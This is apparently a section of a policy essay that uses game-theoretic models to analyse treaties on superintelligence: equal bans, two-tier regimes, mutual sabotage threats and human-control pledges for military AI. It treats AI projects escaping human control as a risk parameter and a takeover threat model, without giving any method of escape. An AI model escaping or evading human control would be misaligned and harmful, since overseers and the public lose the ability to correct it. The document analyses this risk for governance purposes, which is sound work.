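### The same ban with and without control

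The inequality from the last section, *H* > *B* + *V* + *pL*, shows how much depends on control. A ban on AI more capable than today's can illustrate this with invented numbers.

In the first case, anyone who builds the new AI can control it. It would be worth 40 units to the state's armed forces (*B*) and 30 to its economy (*V*), while rivals' versions would do 50 units of harm (*H*). There is a 20% chance (*p*) that a rival would cheat undetected, in which case the state would lose 100 units (*L*). The right-hand side is 40 + 30 + (0.2 × 100), or 90, which is more than the 50 units of harm, so the state should refuse the ban.

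Now assume that every such project has a 20% chance of escaping control, and that each country would lose 500 if it did. The state then has an 80% chance of gaining 70 from its own project and a 20% chance of losing 500, so *B* + *V* falls to −44. The same calculation raises *H* to 140 and *L* to 180.

| Assumption | B + V | H | p | L | B + V + pL | Better for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
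| Builders can control the AI | 70 | 50 | 0.2 | 100 | 90 | Everyone may build it |
| Each project has a 20% chance of escaping control | −44 | 140 | 0.2 | 180 | −8 | Equal ban |

With these numbers, the state should accept the ban once the chance of escape passes about 4%. But if its leaders thought losing control would be no worse than facing a rival's superintelligence without their own, and counted each as a loss of 100, they should accept it only once the chance passes about 20%. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who hold it would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

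Expert estimates of the risk fall on both sides of these thresholds, so two governments with the same interests could reach opposite decisions about a treaty because they believed different scientists.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause. The cost of catastrophe, *C*, is a multiple of what a safe victory is worth. Take two equally capable states, little uncertainty about who would win, and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. Their formulas then give these results:

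- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one state has a large lead, the weaker state can be the one that blocks the agreement. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, that state pauses but the weaker one races, because cutting corners is its only good chance of catching up. Smaller navies had a similar reason to keep submarines when Britain wanted to ban them.

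The model may overstate the benefits of a pause. In the model, a state that pauses carries no risk of catastrophe from its own AI and can still go on to win safely, but a real moratorium might last for decades without making superintelligence safe. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although companies build the systems and governments change.

### Agreements that would ask for less

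If leading states won't accept a ban that applies equally to all states, they might accept an alternative that lets them give up less. Each alternative assumes that AI resembles a different kind of weapon.

| Agreement | When it would make sense | What leading states would give up | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ban above a limit | Nobody can control AI beyond the limit | All more capable AI | Drafts by researchers |
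| Two-tier arrangement | A few states can control it, and its spread is the main danger | Little of their own AI; some freedom to export it | Export controls, but no treaty |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Rivals can see and stop a dangerous project | The attempt to dominate | A proposed strategy |
| Ban on a single use | Human judgement is worth more than speed in that use | One use | Statements by leaders |

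The MIRI draft would apply the same limits to every member but give some members more power than others. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that ran the agreement, and members would restrict chip sales to countries outside the agreement. Wasil and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency also reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology.

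The "Chips for Peace" proposal is closer to the NPT. As Hatz summarises it, members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and jointly withhold the necessary chips from countries that refused to take part. The leading states could then keep building systems that others couldn't.

Banning superintelligence for all but a few states makes sense if it is like a nuclear weapon, which its owner can control but which is dangerous if more states get it. If nobody can control superintelligence, the exempt states' projects are as dangerous as anyone else's, and exempting them defeats the purpose of the ban. AI also spreads more easily than plutonium, so the other states might not go without it for long.

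China would probably accept a two-tier system only if it were in the upper tier. Qing Yuan criticises export controls and "small circles" that exclude developing countries. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other's weapons. The United States and China don't yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

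**Threats of sabotage.** "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the scheme of mutual threats mentioned in the last section, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. The scheme wouldn't require a treaty or foreign inspectors, and each state could keep developing AI as long as its rivals weren't too alarmed. The paper also proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, so in practice the strategy would resemble a two-tier arrangement enforced by threats.

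Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threats would work. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. A government would hesitate to take that risk over computers that looked harmless, but might do so if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so the attacker might misjudge how far along the project was and strike too late to stop it, or so early that the attack would be an unprovoked act of war.

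A treaty might also need to be backed by force. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman think this would rarely be necessary, because states that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. That may be true of governments, but a company or faction that thought it had solved the control problem could see a reason to cheat.

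Governments have made the most progress on promises about particular uses of AI, especially in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states have said they will keep people in charge of those decisions, and they probably give up little by promising this.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that feared losing its arsenal in a first strike might want a similar system. Other governments would find it hard to check whether a state had kept its promise, because software that advises an officer can look much like software that replaces one.

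Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies expect to gain from them on the battlefield. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but the forum works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. Qing Yuan observes that countries set different ethical limits and asks only for a long-term dialogue.

The newest promise is broader. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to a statement quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's account of the meeting is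 short and adds little. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Scharre and Lamberth found in the history of arms control that clear rules are easier to keep than vague ones, and "major" and "involved" are both vague. On a loose reading, the understanding would permit almost everything that armed forces now do with AI. For example, an officer who spends twenty seconds approving a target a machine chose would still count as "involved".
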